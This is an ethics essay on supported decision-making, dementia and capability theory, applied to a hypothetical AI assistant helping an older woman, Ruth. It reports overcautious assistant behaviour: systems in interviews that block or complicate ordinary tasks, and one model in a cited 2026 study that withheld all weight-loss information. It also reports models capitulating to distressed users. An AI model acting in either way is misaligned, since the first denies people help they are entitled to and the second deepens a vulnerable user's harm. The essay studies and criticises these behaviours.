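In 2014 the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defined substitute decision-making by three features: a person loses legal capacity, even for one decision; others can appoint a decision-maker against her will; and that decision-maker follows her supposed best interests. In 2018 the Committee replaced the "and" before the last feature with "or", so any one of the features is now enough. Before the change, a court-appointed representative who faithfully followed the person's wishes arguably fell outside the definition.

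*Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* (2020) summarises the support the Committee wants in place of such arrangements. This support must always respect the person's rights and preferences, be voluntary, fit the person's needs and include safeguards against abuse. It must be open to everyone, however severe their impairment, and must not depend on a capacity assessment. The Committee still presses governments on this. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows it criticising Finland for the large number of disabled people under guardianship despite legal reforms.

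Other authorities read the convention differently. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* reports that two UN bodies, the Human Rights Committee and the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, disagree with the UN disability committee. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (2025) describes the legal scholar Peter Bartlett's view that an agent who steps in when someone loses capacity could be within the spirit of the convention, though not within the disability committee's reading of it. Guidance from the British Medical Association and a report by an Australian Royal Commission both reject a strict division between supporting a person's decision and making it for them, so some decisions made on a person's behalf can count as support.

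Harding and Taşcıoğlu have the best reply to these compromises. They argue that testing capacity separately for each decision encourages others to take over the more complex decisions, which are often the ones that matter most. In *Supported Decision-Making and Paradigm Shifts*, Stavert (2021) concludes that the debate depends on what equal enjoyment of rights requires.

The two sides would agree on much of what an assistant should do. Suppose Ruth has forgotten that she took her tablet and asks an automatic dispenser for another. Under the Act, a carer could have the machine refuse if Ruth cannot follow the explanation. On the Committee's reading, Ruth has always wanted the dose her doctor prescribed, so refusing a second tablet carries out her will. The two sides would also agree about the scam call, because the Committee asks for protection against *undue influence*, which includes deception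 and manipulation.

The Act and the Committee's reading differ when Ruth has had every explanation, nobody is deceiving her, and she still insists on something harmful that she cannot understand. The Act would allow someone else to decide for her, while on the Committee's reading she keeps the right to decide. A developer cannot settle this dispute and should not try to do so through a default setting. The assistant could offer support in every case and leave any decision on Ruth's behalf to a person who has legal authority and is accountable for using it.

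### The dignity of risk

Protection against undue influence must still respect what the Committee calls "the right to take risks and make mistakes". Tanis and Lewis defend a similar idea, the dignity of risk, which is the chance to take reasonable risks.

Suppose Ruth wants to take the bus to the market, although she got lost there in the spring. Anna would like the assistant to talk Ruth out of going. A neighbour her age with a bad hip also takes a risk by going, and nobody proposes to stop him. The assistant could tell Ruth honestly what happened last time, put the route on her phone and suggest that she carry a card with her address.

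The idea has limits. Ruth can accept a risk only if she knows about it, so an assistant that plays down the danger to please her is not respecting her dignity. The idea also does not cover risks to other people. If she lives above another family, preventing a fire in her kitchen protects them too, so the case for it does not rest on paternalism. The word "reasonable" is also vague enough that a nervous relative could call every risk unreasonable. It is better to compare Ruth's risk with those that other people her age take without supervision than to ask whether the assistant could have prevented it.

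### What 45 people with cognitive impairment experienced

Interviews by Meng and colleagues show how existing systems handle these choices. Of the 45 people in their study, 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. Thirty-one, aged 60 to 77, spoke for themselves, and seven doctors and seven relatives spoke for the rest.

Meng and colleagues recruited 45 people through hospitals and community health centres and interviewed each for 35 to 55 minutes. About half had used medical question-answering assistants, 28 had used health management apps, 15 had used memory or other cognitive training, and 12 had used a chatbot for company. The researchers identified five design mechanisms from the interviews.

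| Mechanism | What the system does | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Capability constraint | Limits what it will answer or how certain it sounds | It told a man with dizziness that there were many possible causes and that he should see a doctor |
| Human oversight | Brings in a relative or doctor before the user can act | It would not change a reminder time without a second person's face recognition |
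| Cognitive engagement | Asks questions and gives hints before answers | It helped a man find his medicine by asking whether he had opened a certain drawer |
| Relationship regulation | Limits long chats and suggests other activities | It stopped talking and told a man to do something else |
| Risk transparency and control | Discloses recording and risks, often with settings that relatives manage | It announced that it was recording, so a man no longer dared to say everything |

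Only cognitive engagement is *enabling* support, which helps a person understand and judge for herself. The other four are mainly *protective*. They reduce risk by limiting the system or moving part of the decision to someone else. Protection can allow an otherwise unsafe activity to continue, but it treats the person's judgment as something to manage.

Almost all the participants with mild impairment described some conflict with these mechanisms. One man objected to asking his family about matters he could settle alone: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Yet he trusted the system more because it had declined to diagnose his dizziness. Another man wanted only a general idea of a health problem, but the system kept sending him to a doctor. A woman said the accessibility features had become barriers because they added steps, other people and time limits to tasks she could already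 do.

Enabling support drew complaints too. The man who needed a second face to change his reminder also disliked the constant questions, which continued when he was tired. He wanted to chat and get information like anyone else, and said, "This kind of care makes me suffocate." An assistant that made Ruth recall every step of a recipe at the end of a long day could be just as oppressive as one that took over the cooking. Whether to enable or protect her is therefore a separate question from whether she wants either at that moment.

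Complaints almost disappeared from the accounts of people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of success and suggest other explanations. These people used the systems less often and for narrower purposes, such as checking reminders. Some may no longer have been able to recognise a restriction or object to it. Carers had also taken over much of the work. One said, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." Doctors and relatives often checked the system's suggestions before the person heard them.

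Some people may really have come to prefer more limits. A man with moderate impairment said that simplified information would once have made him angry but was now just right. His comment is direct evidence that what he wanted had changed, whereas a carer's remark that a woman does whatever people tell her is evidence only of her behaviour. Meng and colleagues drew conclusions about how people felt only from the 31 who spoke for themselves.

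If developers judge a system by carers' satisfaction, the design that best suppresses a person's participation may score highest. Meng and colleagues recommend asking people while their impairment is still mild. Ruth could say now which decisions she considers her own, and the system should explain why any other decision needs a second person.

The researchers interviewed each participant only once, often about past events, so they could not follow anyone as their impairment progressed. The interview guide used themes that resemble the five mechanisms, which may have encouraged people to describe those features, although the researchers say that they coded the transcripts without it. The complaints are still good evidence that blanket protection burdens some people, because they concern specific incidents and often came from people who valued other parts of the same systems.

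### The hazard of guessing impairment

Meng and colleagues want systems to adjust their protection as a person's needs change, with clinicians helping to set the rules. The signals they suggest include slow responses, changes in how someone interacts, and expressions of frustration. This approach is attractive for people whose impairment a doctor has already assessed, but it is risky if a general assistant uses such signals to guess who is impaired.

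Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 2%, or 200, have a cognitive impairment. A detector has 90% *sensitivity*, so it catches 180 of them and misses 20. It also has 90% *specificity*, so it correctly clears 8,820 of the other 9,800 users and wrongly flags 980. Of the 1,160 people it flags, only 180, about 16%, are impaired. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Setting | People flagged | Impaired people among them |
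|---|---|---|
| General assistant, as above | 1,160 | 180 (16%) |
| Specificity of 99% | 278 | 180 (65%) |
| Service where 20% of users are impaired | 2,600 | 1,800 (69%) |

Testing people twice would have limited benefit, because someone who types slowly because of arthritis, or writes in a second language, will get a similar result next week. If the errors were random, requiring two positive results would leave 162 impaired people and 98 others flagged. Because some errors would repeat, the number of others would be higher.

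A user correctly flagged as impaired may still have the legal capacity to make the decision in front of her. If half of the 180 impaired users do, only 90 of the 1,160 flagged people, about 8%, lack that capacity. A detector that works from conversational behaviour also comes close to inferring what a person can decide from how she behaves, which the Mental Capacity Act forbids.

The harm from these errors depends on what the assistant does next. If it offers a shorter explanation and asks whether that helped, the 980 people lose a few seconds. If it demands a relative's approval for payments, they lose control of their money, and some may have no relative they trust. The 20 people it missed would also go without help it could have offered everyone. It is safer to offer all users plain language, confirmations and easy cancellation, and to base restrictions on what a person has asked for or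 on someone's legal authority.

### Yielding to a distressed user

An assistant can also fail by never overriding anyone. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested three commercial models with invented messages from a distressed 30-year-old. The person first says that the day felt like dying and asks for help to keep going, then complains that people treat anyone of 30 as past their prime. Finally, the person asks for one of three things that might win respect: a designer bag, a famous partner, or weight loss through drugs and surgery. Lee ran each version 100 times on each model, for a total of 900 sessions.

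In at least 83 of every 100 sessions, each model told the user that what they wanted would not solve the underlying problem. The models differed in how often they went on to help the user get it or endorsed it as a way to gain status. The table gives both counts per 100 sessions.

| Request | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer bag | 0 | 74 | 98 |
| A famous partner | 0 | 100 | 98 |
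| Weight loss, drugs and surgery | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Lee uses the term *adaptive capitulation* for cases where an assistant agrees that the world is unfair to the user, then uses that agreement as a reason to supply what it has just discouraged. Grok, for example, sympathised with the user's pain at having no famous partner, then recommended dating apps and venues. This differs from ordinary flattery because the assistant openly disagrees that the purchase or partner will help. A distressed person may skip that warning and take only the shopping advice.

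The figures include every response that helped with the request, even though many of these gave a warning with the advice and did not use the unfairness to justify the advice, so they do not measure how common adaptive capitulation is. GPT was also inconsistent when given the same messages about the bag. It both warned and helped in 60 sessions, only warned in 26 and only helped in 14.

Claude's record of zero was not a clear success either. It withheld all practical information about weight loss and asked an average of four questions in each reply about the bag. Lee objects that this treats the person's goal as wholly illegitimate, and cites Sen to argue that people should be left able to choose. An adult does not lack capacity just because they are upset and want to lose weight. Claude could have explained the risks of surgery and left the decision to the user, so the refusal is also hard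 to justify by London and Heidari's criteria.

Lee proposes that an assistant add the smallest cue that keeps another interpretation of the problem open, without contesting the user's goal. Nobody has tested whether this helps. The study used an imagined person with no cognitive impairment instead of real users, and its models date from March 2026. Lee also doubts that automated classifiers can reliably tell lasting vulnerability from a passing mood, which is another reason not to make help depend on them.

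Ruth might say one evening that her friends have stopped coming because she is losing her mind, and ask which expensive hampers would bring them back. A good reply would mention that two of the friends came to dinner last month, if that is true, and offer to ring one of them. If Ruth still wants to send a hamper, the assistant could suggest starting with one or placing the order in the morning, but it should help her choose, because the money and the friends are hers. It would be capitulating if it agreed that people are cruel about dementia and ordered five hampers at £80 each, and overprotective if it refused to discuss presents and sent a note to Anna.

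## Severe impairment and values that change with dementia

Ruth can still decide whether to send her friends a hamper, but Sesha, the daughter of the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, has never been able to make such a decision. Sesha has cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability, and she cannot speak, walk unaided, or wash, dress or feed herself. She loves music, water and affection. No known support would bring her to a threshold for practical reason, Nussbaum's term for the ability to plan one's own life.

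Ruth may lose that ability too as her disease advances. Long before then, she may start asking for things she used to reject. Both possibilities are a problem for an assistant that aims to protect capabilities and relies on the user's considered values to decide which capabilities matter.

### One list for everyone

*Beyond the Social Contract* (Nussbaum, 2003) applies the same ten capabilities to Sesha as to everyone else, and Nussbaum developed this position further in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). She bases human dignity on the life of a needy, social animal that begins as a baby and often ends up dependent again. In her view, the need for care is part of human dignity, and independence is a temporary phase. Theories that base dignity on reason leave Sesha with little or none.

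She does not add care to the list as an eleventh capability, because good care should support all ten. A helper who washes Sesha gently protects her health and bodily integrity, and one who puts on music supports her senses, her emotions and her play. The list could also help an assistant. If Ruth could no longer express any values, someone could still check each heading and notice that she had not been outdoors for a week, or that nobody had touched her except to wash her.

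Nussbaum also has a tactical reason for keeping one list. *Nussbaum* (Stein, 2009) quotes her warning that a separate list or a lower threshold for people with impairments would be "an easy way of getting off the hook". It would let officials assume from the start that an expensive goal was impossible. American schools long excluded children with intellectual disabilities, claiming that they were uneducable or cost too much. In 1972 a federal court ruled that a funding shortage in the District of Columbia's schools must not fall more heavily on these children than on others.

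When a person cannot exercise a capability herself, Nussbaum would have a guardian exercise it for her. In *Creating Capabilities*, she adds that the guardian may even supply part of the internal capability, for example by voting on behalf of someone who cannot form a view about the candidates. She excludes only people incapable of any active striving, such as those in a permanent vegetative state. Her earlier paper, *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009), argues that equal citizenship requires civil and political rights as well as medical care, housing and schooling.

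*Frontiers of Justice* also accepts that functioning should replace capability as the goal in areas where a person cannot choose. If someone cannot weigh up medical treatment or judge whether a job is dangerous, others should make sure that they are healthy and safe, not merely that they have the opportunity to be. Capability remains the goal in other areas, so a woman who cannot assess an operation should still choose which jumper to wear if she can.

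### What a guardian cannot do for someone

Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, accept that helpers can make many people with cognitive impairments more autonomous. They deny that helpers can do this for people who lack self-consciousness and practical reason altogether. A guardian who votes on behalf of such a person may protect her interests better, but the guardian has made the decision and the person has not voted.

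The difficulty is plainer with jury service. Jurors have to set their own interests aside, so the guardian has none of the disabled person's interests to represent. Nussbaum concedes that the guardian would use her own judgment and that bringing the person into the jury room would be pointless, but to her the important thing is that the person's name is in the pool. Wasserman and McMahan call this a charade. They also point out that no country lets guardians vote on behalf of 12-year-olds, yet nobody concludes from this that children lack human dignity.

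They note that citizens may vote foolishly, but a guardian with a duty to protect someone's interests cannot responsibly cast a foolish vote for her. The same applies to many other choices. Ruth can skip lunch because she is enjoying her book, but a guardian who made that choice for her would be neglecting her. A capability includes the freedom to choose badly or not at all, and a guardian cannot exercise that freedom for someone else. For a person who can make no choices, the capability approach therefore has much the same implications as a welfare theory with a list of goods, except that under the capability approach, plenty of one good cannot make up for a serious lack of another.

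*Equality, Freedom, and/or Justice for All* (2009) raises a related difficulty from disability studies, a field that tends to emphasise disabled people representing themselves. An emphasis on guardians may be unavoidable for Sesha, but it could encourage people to speak for others who can speak for themselves. The paper's author, Michael Bérubé, has a son with Down syndrome, whom Nussbaum also discusses.

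An assistant could guard against this by keeping honest records. If it notes that Ruth had soup on Tuesday, it should also note whether she chose the soup alone, chose it with help, or ate what someone had chosen for her. If the entries shift over a month from Ruth choosing alone to others choosing for her, Anna and Ruth's doctor should know, even if Ruth has eaten well throughout.

### Kittay's objection

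Kittay, in *Equality, Dignity and Disability*, calls Nussbaum's list of capabilities a fine one but objects to using it as a standard for a fully human life. Nussbaum wrote that a life with no possibility of exercising certain capabilities, at any level, is not fully human. She also called the situation of Kittay's daughter, Sesha, tragic because her abilities differ so much from those of most human beings. Kittay replies that the list, used this way, excludes Sesha from the group whose dignity it was meant to protect.

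When Sesha was born, Kittay had imagined a different future for her, and at first she saw the impairments as a tragedy. Sesha enjoys music, good food, birdsong and the people around her, and Kittay now thinks the tragedy lies instead in a society that fails to include people like Sesha.

She describes how the director of the home where Sesha lives saw a carer wheeling Sesha back from the bathroom in a towel, along a corridor where male residents and staff might meet her. The director thought this an affront to Sesha's dignity and had an equipment room at the back converted into a bedroom for her. Around 1960, the director had worked in an institution where staff marched ten or twelve naked men into a room and hosed them down.

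Sesha may not have minded the corridor. Kittay considers whether the director just thought that Sesha might mind, and that a new bedroom was worth providing to avoid that risk. But Kittay thinks Sesha was owed the privacy either way. In her view, dignity comes from relationships of care, not from any ability a person has. Everyone alive is "some mother's child", someone whom another person valued enough to keep alive. On this view, Anna could not justify a camera in Ruth's bathroom merely by pointing out that Ruth no longer notices it.

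Kittay's view also implies a limit on what an assistant can achieve. She ties dignity to being cared for by someone who is herself worthy of care, and to having one's worth recognized by another. If she is right, an assistant that took over all of Ruth's care could keep her clean, fed and amused but still leave out something essential to her dignity.

Her account also has an uncomfortable implication. She accepts that an infant whom nobody has taken in or would be prepared to take in does not yet have equal dignity in the full sense. Yet that infant surely has the strongest claim on everyone else. Care is a less specific guide than the list of ten capabilities for judging whether a particular home or assistant is doing well. It seems better to keep the list for checking what support a person needs and to drop the claim that falling short of it makes a life tragic or less human.

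Even then, a threshold can be a burden. In a 2007 review of *Frontiers of Justice*, Silvers and Stein warn that people who cannot reach the usual level may face stigma for failing, or blame for refusing treatment that would bring them closer to it. Their example is the pressure on deaf people to accept cochlear implants instead of using sign language. An assistant that drilled Ruth in dates and names every morning to raise her score for practical reason would put her under similar pressure.

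### Fitting the threshold to the person

London and Heidari fit the threshold to the person, so no one is held to an impossible standard. But as Nussbaum foresaw, people can use such a threshold to excuse poor support. Suppose we score practical reason from 0 to 10, with the usual threshold at 5. A man with a severe intellectual disability scores 1 without help. With picture cards and a patient helper, he can choose his meals and outings, and scores 3.

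If the threshold stays at 5, he falls short with or without the picture cards, so a pass-or-fail test gives nobody credit for providing them. If it drops to 1, he passes without them, and the provider can save the money. Of the thresholds 1, 3 and 5, only 3 requires the cards. The assistant should therefore be judged against the best level he can reach with support, not his level when it starts helping him. Keeping the usual 5 on record as well would remind everyone that he is still worse off than other people and that a new kind of support might help.

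Nussbaum says something close to this in a passage Stein quotes, asking society to provide as many of the capabilities, "and as fully, as is possible". Stein objects that "possible" has no natural limit, because another specialist or research project can nearly always raise someone's ability, or the chance of raising it, by a tiny amount. He would lower the threshold until the expense was reasonable for the gain, and he admits that this brings in utilitarianism indirectly. His objection is sound about public money, but it doesn't excuse a developer who leaves out picture cards.

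The best level Ruth can reach will fall over time. Someone independent of the provider should revise it, because otherwise the assistant's own failures could lower the standard. If the assistant stopped asking her what she wanted to eat, she might soon stop answering such questions, and a careless assessor would conclude that she no longer could.

### Past values or present interests

Suppose that soon after her diagnosis Ruth told the assistant never to listen in the background or report on her day, even if she later asked it to. Three years on, she asks it every morning to stay with her until bedtime. When it falls silent, she goes from room to room calling for it.

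In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for following the earlier instruction. He distinguishes people's *experiential interests* in things they enjoy, such as a good meal or a game of softball, from their *critical interests* in what they believe makes their lives good as a whole, such as being close to their children or keeping their integrity. People can be mistaken about their critical interests, and their lives can go worse in this respect without their feeling any worse.

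Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had visited and described. She opened her mystery novels at random pages and painted much the same picture every day. The student thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagines that Margo had signed a document years earlier, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He argues for following it on two grounds:

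- Autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Someone with advanced dementia can no longer do this, so respecting her autonomy means respecting the decisions she made when she could.
- Her best interests include her critical interests. She can no longer think about her life as a whole, but it is still her life, and the way it ends can still make it better or worse by her own standards.

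He allows that there may be other good reasons not to let Margo die, but he thinks that treating her violates her autonomy.

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people plan their lives as a coherent story. Many take things as they come, and care more about how their days go than Dworkin supposes. People who write instructions about dementia also know little about what it will be like for them. Unlike a competent patient who refuses surgery, Margo can no longer consider new facts and change her mind. Dresser also raises the possibility, familiar from philosophical work on personal identity, that too little psychological connection remains for the earlier person to have special authority over the later one. Margo can still suffer and enjoy herself, and Dresser would not withhold treatment from her because of an old document while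 she is content.

Both of them treat someone like Margo mainly as a person with present feelings and past convictions. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still have values. A person who values something, rather than just wanting it, thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring about it, and her sense of her own worth may depend on living up to it. She doesn't need to remember her life story or see it as a whole to do this.

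Jaworska gives the example of Dr B., a patient whom the psychologist Steven Sabat studied. Dr B. had trouble with everyday tasks, but he regarded his part in Sabat's research as important scientific work and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". He could not have organised the research himself, but Jaworska argues that he did not need to, since other people can work out the means to an end that someone values. On her view, a person who still has values can be autonomous with this help.

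The three views have different implications for Ruth. For Dworkin, it matters why she wanted privacy. If she believed that being watched was degrading, privacy was a critical interest, which survives her forgetting it. If she just found the assistant's interruptions irritating, it was an experiential interest, which ended when the irritation did. Dresser would point to Ruth as she is now, calling from room to room. When Ruth gave her instruction, she was probably picturing a nosy daughter, not an empty flat that frightened her.

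Jaworska would want to know whether Ruth's present request expresses a value. If Ruth says that people should not sit alone all day and that she has always kept an open house, she is expressing a value she has held for decades. If she can say only that she is scared, her request still matters, but anything that relieved the fear would meet it.

Jaworska's point about means suggests a solution. Ruth once refused surveillance and now wants company. She can no longer work out how to have company without being watched, but an assistant can. It could stay on and talk to her, keep no recording and send nothing to Anna. It could also ring a friend, or ask Anna to find someone to visit in the afternoons. Before deciding whether to follow Ruth's earlier or current wishes, anyone who looks after her should check whether a single arrangement could satisfy both.

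They should also find out what caused the change. If her friends stopped coming in the spring, the request is a sign that she has lost much of her capability for affiliation, and an assistant that talks all day may hide the loss. The assistant may also have caused her attachment to it, and its provider may profit from every extra hour of use, so the provider should not be the one to decide whether her new wish is authentic.

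Some conflicts will remain. Suppose Ruth is calm at night only if she knows Anna can see her on a camera, something she used to dread. Dworkin's view counts against the camera if Ruth's dread expressed a conviction about dignity. But leaving her terrified for the sake of a principle she no longer recognises would be cruel. Since someone can take the camera down after a week, it seems right to give her present distress more weight and try the camera in her bedroom only, while looking for something less intrusive.

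Her earlier values should count for much more in choices that nobody can undo, such as selling her flat or publishing recordings of her. She might agree to either in a cheerful mood without understanding it, so a person with legal authority should decide.

### Guessing what a person would have chosen

Doctors and courts often rely on *substituted judgment*, which means making the decision a person would have made if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into the factual question of what the patient would choose in her present circumstances if she had the capacity to decide, and the moral claim that others ought to make that choice. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* contrasts substituted judgment with the *best interests* standard, which means choosing whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being.

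Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and asked their relatives or other surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when patients had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes. The questions were hypothetical, so accuracy in a real emergency may differ. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* adds that many surrogates find the task very stressful, partly because they feel solely responsible for a decision that may mean life or death.

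Relatives can also be wrong about small things. Anna might remember that her mother loved opera and have the assistant play it every afternoon, although Ruth now covers her ears when it plays. A carer who fills in a questionnaire for Ruth can make the same kind of mistake.

Even an accurate guess about what Ruth would want if she were competent would not settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser, because substituted judgment treats the competent person's view as the one that counts, and Dresser disputes that. The guess also depends on how much the imagined Ruth knows about living with dementia, which someone has to decide. If Anna imagines her mother restored to health for an hour and looking at her present life, Ruth might repeat that nobody may watch her, or she might see how frightened she is and agree to be watched. The more she knows, the more likely she is to agree.

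### Predicting choices from surveys

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that would use what similar people say they want to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the large surveys it would need, which would record people's age, sex, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and their choices in imagined medical situations. Rid and Wendler thought such a model could predict an average person's preferences as accurately as relatives could.

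Suppose 75% of people in Ruth's position would want antibiotics for pneumonia. Someone who knew nothing about Ruth and answered yes for everybody would be right 75% of the time, more often than the relatives in the pooled studies. But they would be wrong about every patient who would refuse. This method serves patients worse the more unusual their values are, and unusual values are a large part of the reason for asking what a particular patient would want.

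Critics also object that a population model uses the wrong kind of evidence, even when it gives the right answer. Ruth, who is 78, might refuse a feeding tube because meals have always meant company to her. A model could predict her refusal from the choices of other women her age, but that prediction would not be based on her reason for refusing.

### A model trained on a person's own writings

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, answer this criticism by proposing a language model further trained on material from one patient, such as her messages, posts and earlier treatment decisions. The model would use what she had written and done to predict, for example, whether she would want a feeding tube. They argue that this is technically feasible, and that the predictions would reflect the patient's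 own reasons better than a survey could.

Their article proposes the system but does not report a trial of it, and the nearest evidence comes from a different task. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer a social survey as each of them. It matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. That is impressive, but the participants were giving their current opinions, and none was facing a feeding tube or predicting life with dementia.

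A proper test would ask people with early dementia about realistic choices and compare how well a relative, a survey model and a personal model predicted their answers. It would have to ask everyone twice, as Park and colleagues did, to measure how often people repeat their own answers. If they do so only 80% of the time, a predictor that is right 68% of the time is 85% as accurate as people's own earlier answers. The test should also follow people as their disease progresses and check whether the predicted choices still suit them.

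*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* poses a dilemma for these personalised predictors, called P4s for short. Ruth's case shows how it can arise. If she wrote to a friend that she would never want a feeding tube, Anna can read the letter and needs no model. If she wrote only about recipes and the weather, a model has little relevant evidence, and its confident answer may mostly reflect what other people say. The dilemma is weaker when the evidence is dozens of remarks scattered over twenty years. A model could then help by finding the passages and showing them to Anna, who could judge for herself what they meant.

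People also write differently for different readers. Ruth may have been brave in letters to her sister and gloomy in her diary. Her messages contain her friends' secrets as well as her own, so her consent does not cover everything in them. An answer written in her voice could also persuade a frightened family too easily. A fluent paragraph that begins "I have always said" sounds as if Ruth herself had spoken, and it leaves less room for doubt than "Your mother would probably refuse."

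The most important objection here is that old writings describe an earlier self. A model trained on Ruth's letters would lead the assistant to leave her alone, because the woman who wrote them insisted on privacy. However accurately it reflected the letters, it would miss the mornings when she called from room to room. Adding recent conversations would help, but the developer would have to choose how much they counted against the letters. The developer would then be taking a side in the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser through the weighting of training data, where it is hard to see. It would be better for a human decision-maker to treat the model's prediction as one piece of evidence, with the date of each source beside it.

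### What to record early and what to keep asking

Most people never write an advance directive, and those who do often fail to cover the situation that arises. An assistant that talks to Ruth every day could keep a better record of her wishes while she can still explain them. The reason behind a wish is the most useful thing to record. If the record says only that Ruth wants "no cameras", nobody can tell whether she would accept a microphone, but it would help them to know that she said "I don't want Anna to see me in a muddle". The assistant should record her own words, date them, and read them back to her every few months so that she can correct them.

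It should also ask her directly whether she would want people to hold her to her rule about privacy if she were later frightened and begging for company. She may want some instructions to be binding and others to be set aside if her wishes change. She can also say whom she trusts to decide when the record doesn't fit the situation. Her answers will still rest on guesses about dementia, so they should guide later decisions without always controlling them.

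| Matter | Record early | Keep asking |
|---|---|---|
| Company and privacy | Why being watched bothers her, and who must not see her at her worst | Whether she wants company now, and whose |
| Food and cooking | The dishes and guests that matter to her, and anything she would never want to eat | What she fancies today, and whether she would like to stir or just watch |
| A care home | What would make one bearable, and who should decide if she cannot | Which belongings to take, and whether she is settling in |
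| Medical treatment | What she would accept in order to live longer, and why | Whether a treatment hurts or frightens her |

The questions will have to become simpler. Ruth may one day be unable to answer "What would you like for lunch?" but still reach for the soup when someone shows her two bowls. *Conceptualizing citizenship in dementia* (O'Connor, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 49 articles and found a strong emphasis on such forms of agency. Several of the articles describe people with advanced dementia expressing themselves through their bodies when they can no longer do so in words, and supporting them depends on other people noticing this.

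The review is better evidence that carers should look for these signs than that anyone can interpret them reliably. All 27 of the original studies were qualitative, and only three of the 49 articles explicitly stated that they had co-authors living with dementia. An assistant that can hear Ruth but not see her will be especially likely to misread her, since silence could mean that she is content, asleep or upset. It should ask whoever is in the room, and report what Ruth did instead of what it thinks she felt. If it reports that she pushed the bowl away twice, Anna can consider whether the soup was too hot.

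## Who owes the support, and how much

A capability claim specifies what a person is due, but not who must provide it. If Ruth can choose her lunch only when someone shows her two bowls, she might look to Anna, the council or the company that runs her assistant for that help. The company could reply that it only sold her software, and that helping her choose lunch is her family's responsibility.

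### From reliance to duty

A *special duty* is one that someone owes to particular people rather than everyone. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that when one person's interests are vulnerable to what another does, the other has a special responsibility to protect them, which is greater the more they can affect those interests. Doctors owe their patients more than any contract lists, and grown children owe something to parents with whom they never signed anything. On a common view, by contrast, special duties come from promises and contracts, which would leave Ruth with whatever the terms of service offer.

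Applied to an assistant, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of Ruth's central capabilities depend on the assistant, because without it she would miss tablets, leave bills unpaid and lose touch with friends.
2. Anyone who invites a person to rely on them for such important interests, and is well placed to protect those interests, has a special duty to do so.
3. The company that provides the assistant invited Ruth's reliance and controls how the assistant works.
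4. The company therefore has a special duty to Ruth and owes her more than the seller of an ordinary tool would.

The second premise requires an invitation, which Goodin's own principle does not, to answer the objection that Ruth could otherwise impose a duty on a stranger just by relying on him. If she tracked her tablets in a spreadsheet, its maker would owe her very little, because it never offered to look after her health. A company that advertises reminders for older people and gives its product a warm voice and a long memory has made such an offer, even if it warns in the small print that nobody should rely on the product.

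An assistant differs from a tool because its provider keeps control after the sale. A kettle maker must sell Ruth a safe kettle, but it can't later change how the kettle works. An assistant's provider can change the assistant's behaviour overnight, raise the price or close her account, and it holds the records she would need to move to a competitor. *Beneficent Intelligence* compares the stakes of relying on an AI system for critical tasks to those of illness or a natural disaster. Reliance can create such stakes even for someone who faced no emergency before.

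The first premise is true of only some users. An accountant who uses the same product can check its work and replace it in an afternoon, so the provider owes her little beyond ordinary care. The provider may not know which of its customers resemble Ruth, but it can know that some do, just as a bus company knows that some passengers can't manage steps.

### Governments, software and families

Nussbaum assigns the duty to secure central capabilities mainly to governments. If individuals had to secure everyone's capabilities, conscientious people would do other people's share and have little time for their own lives. Governments can also spread the cost fairly through taxes.

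In *Frontiers of Justice*, Nussbaum gives duties to companies as well as governments, and holds multinationals responsible for promoting capabilities in the countries where they operate. A sensible division is that the government owes Ruth the threshold, including home care if she needs it, while the provider must not undermine the capabilities she has and must take care over the tasks it has accepted. The provider does not have to buy Ruth food if she can't afford it, but if the assistant has taken over her shopping and stops ordering food after an update, the provider has to put that right.

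London and Heidari add that the best way to support someone may be to give her more resources, improve her skills or change the society around her. Ruth may need a bus that stops nearer the market more than she needs a better assistant. If the company alone had to meet her needs, everyone would have a reason to look for software solutions.

The company that builds an assistant owes the obligations of care to its users. Xu and colleagues assign these obligations to the system itself because it is designed to elicit trust, but a program can't pay compensation, answer to a court or decide how long the company will keep it running. "The assistant should not deceive Ruth" is best read as shorthand for the company's duty to build and supervise an assistant that doesn't deceive her. Even if a future AI system could have duties of its own, its developer would still have these.

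Two companies may share the duty. Ruth's assistant could come from a small firm that pays a larger developer to use its model. The developer controls how the model behaves, while the firm controls the reminders, the price and the telephone line that Anna rings when something goes wrong. Goodin argues that when a person's interests are vulnerable to a group, the group's members must organise a joint scheme to protect her. The two companies should therefore agree in advance who will warn Ruth, and how early, if the developer retires the model.

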